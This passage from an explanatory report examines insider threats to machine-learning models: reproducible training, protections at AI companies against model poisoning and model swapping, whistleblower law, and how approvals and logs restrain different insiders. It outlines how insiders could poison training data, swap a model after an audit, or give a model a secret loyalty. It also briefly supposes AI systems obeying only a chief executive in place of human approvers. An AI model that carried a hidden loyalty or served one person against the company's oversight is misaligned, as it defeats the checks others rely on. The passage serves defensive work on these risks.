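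Independent retraining would be the most direct check, but two computers normally don't produce exactly the same model from the same data. Computers round their results, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Gensyn, describes a 1.6-billion-parameter language model that avoids this problem. Its training software fixes the order of every sum, so an ordinary computer can repeat any training step and get an identical result. Many volunteers can each check a few steps against the published hashes, so none of them has to repeat the whole run.

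This made training take 29.5 days on 48 chips, about five times the computing time needed with ordinary optimised software. Gensyn also published all the data and code, which few companies would do with a valuable model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that their method does not remove bias, because it shows only that the developer trained the model as declared, and the declared data can be biased. It also reproduces whatever starting value the developer picked.

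Retraining a small credit model takes little compute, so a separate team at the lender could do it 50 times with starting values the insider did not choose. As in a multiverse analysis, the team could then see whether the insider's model stood out from the 50 retrained models.

### Protection against insiders at AI companies

To guard against the poisoning of advanced models, Forethought proposed in January 2026 that AI companies stop anyone from replacing a widely used model or its instructions, audit their finished models, and keep a tamper-proof record of all the training data. The author, an outsider writing in what Forethought called a rough research note, suspected that the leading companies were then reliably doing only the audits. If so, an insider would have found it easier to swap in a different model after the audit than to poison the training data.

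The companies' statements have mostly been about theft. In 2024, OpenAI described a system that could require several people to approve access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to the weights and had tightened its procedures for making changes. Its policy at the time did not require this level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Two-person authorisation makes a model harder to copy and probably harder to replace, but it does not ensure that anyone reviews the training data. Outsiders also have few ways to check whether companies follow these procedures.

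Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to help. Its teams would test the companies' security, and private firms, with the companies' knowledge, would try to poison leading models. They also propose new research programmes, voluntary security standards from NIST, and a centre where companies and national security agencies share information about threats. The tests seem the most useful of these against a chief executive, who can choose the company's internal testers but not the government's.

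### Protecting people who report wrongdoing

A colleague may know about a plan that was never logged. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the largest AI developers who report risks of critical safety incidents, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. This protection is quite narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks and who have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and withhold reports from any officer or director accused in them.

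A safety researcher who discovered that the chief executive had given a powerful model a secret loyalty might well qualify. An engineer who found strange files while preparing training data might not qualify if managing safety risks was not part of the job. SB 53 does not help workers at the lender, because the lender does not develop such models. They would have to rely on more general laws, such as California's protection for employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or a superior.

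The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers many more employers. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel. If someone reports a breach and then suffers for it, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive applies to listed areas of EU law, including financial services, consumer protection and data protection, and the Artificial Intelligence Act extends it to breaches of that Act. General discrimination law is not on the list, though member states may add it. Protection for an employee who reported Model 2 could therefore depend on the country.

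### A junior engineer, a team lead and a chief executive

The same control can stop one insider and barely inconvenience another.

| Control | Junior engineer | Team lead | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Has to deceive a colleague | May be able to pick the approver | Can waive the approval |
| Reasons written in advance | Seldom writes them | Writes them, so can keep them vague | Can order an exception |
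| Log with hashes held outside | Cannot alter it unnoticed | Cannot alter it unnoticed | Can stop the logging, but leaves a gap |
| Starting value from a public source | Cannot choose it | Cannot choose it | Can order another run, which leaves a record |
| Protected reporting | Colleagues can tell the lead | Colleagues must go over the lead's head | Colleagues need the board or an outside authority |

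Banerjee and Aarne warn that junior staff handle training data and models directly but attract less attention than executives. Ordinary separation of duties works well against junior staff because someone else has to accept their data.

The lender's insider has about as much power as a team lead. Leads often write the decision record, choose the reviewers and present the results, so the person these three controls should restrain may be the one running them. The reviewer should therefore report to a different manager, and the training software should send its list of candidates directly to that reviewer.

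Banerjee and Aarne point out that chief executives can often override security controls. A company could require that the board approve any waiver and that a record of it be sent outside the company immediately. The executive could still waive a control, but could not later claim that it had been in force. However, a second approval would add no protection if AI systems that obeyed only the executive had replaced both approvers.

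### Cost, delay and box-ticking

These controls take time. If a large engineering team makes 200 changes a day and a second person needs ten minutes to review each one, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, roughly the work of four full-time employees. Banerjee and Aarne think this kind of burden is a major reason companies don't adopt these measures, and they call for research into versions that interfere less with people's work. The lender could avoid most of the effort by requiring a second approval only for changes to the data sources, target, threshold or released model.

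Delay can also hurt applicants. If a faulty threshold is refusing hundreds of creditworthy people, the lender should not have to wait a week for a signature before correcting it. The lender therefore needs an emergency procedure, but an insider will be tempted to use it for changes that are not emergencies. Reviewing every emergency change within a few days would limit the damage.

Approvers also get bored. Someone who has approved 500 changes and refused none may be working with excellent engineers or may have stopped reading. The company can find out by occasionally submitting a model with an obvious fault. If it never checks, a malicious insider can use the approvals as a defence, showing a regulator a completed form and three signatures.

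Requiring people to write down their reasons in advance limits what an insider can do later, even though people will learn to write innocent reasons. If the record makes accuracy the only criterion, the insider cannot pick a less accurate model without contradicting it. If it also includes a rule for ties, the insider may be unable to choose Model 2. The insider's safest course is to leave the rule for ties vague, but a reviewer can object to that at the time without accusing anyone. The same record helps an honest engineer, who can show years later that a disputed choice had an ordinary reason from the start.

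Some insiders would be able to hide their intent even from a careful reviewer. An insider might know from an earlier job that predicting profit per loan widens the gap between groups. That person can recommend the target before any model exists and give a business reason that nothing in the later records will contradict. The lender could still discover the target's effect by retraining the model with a different target.
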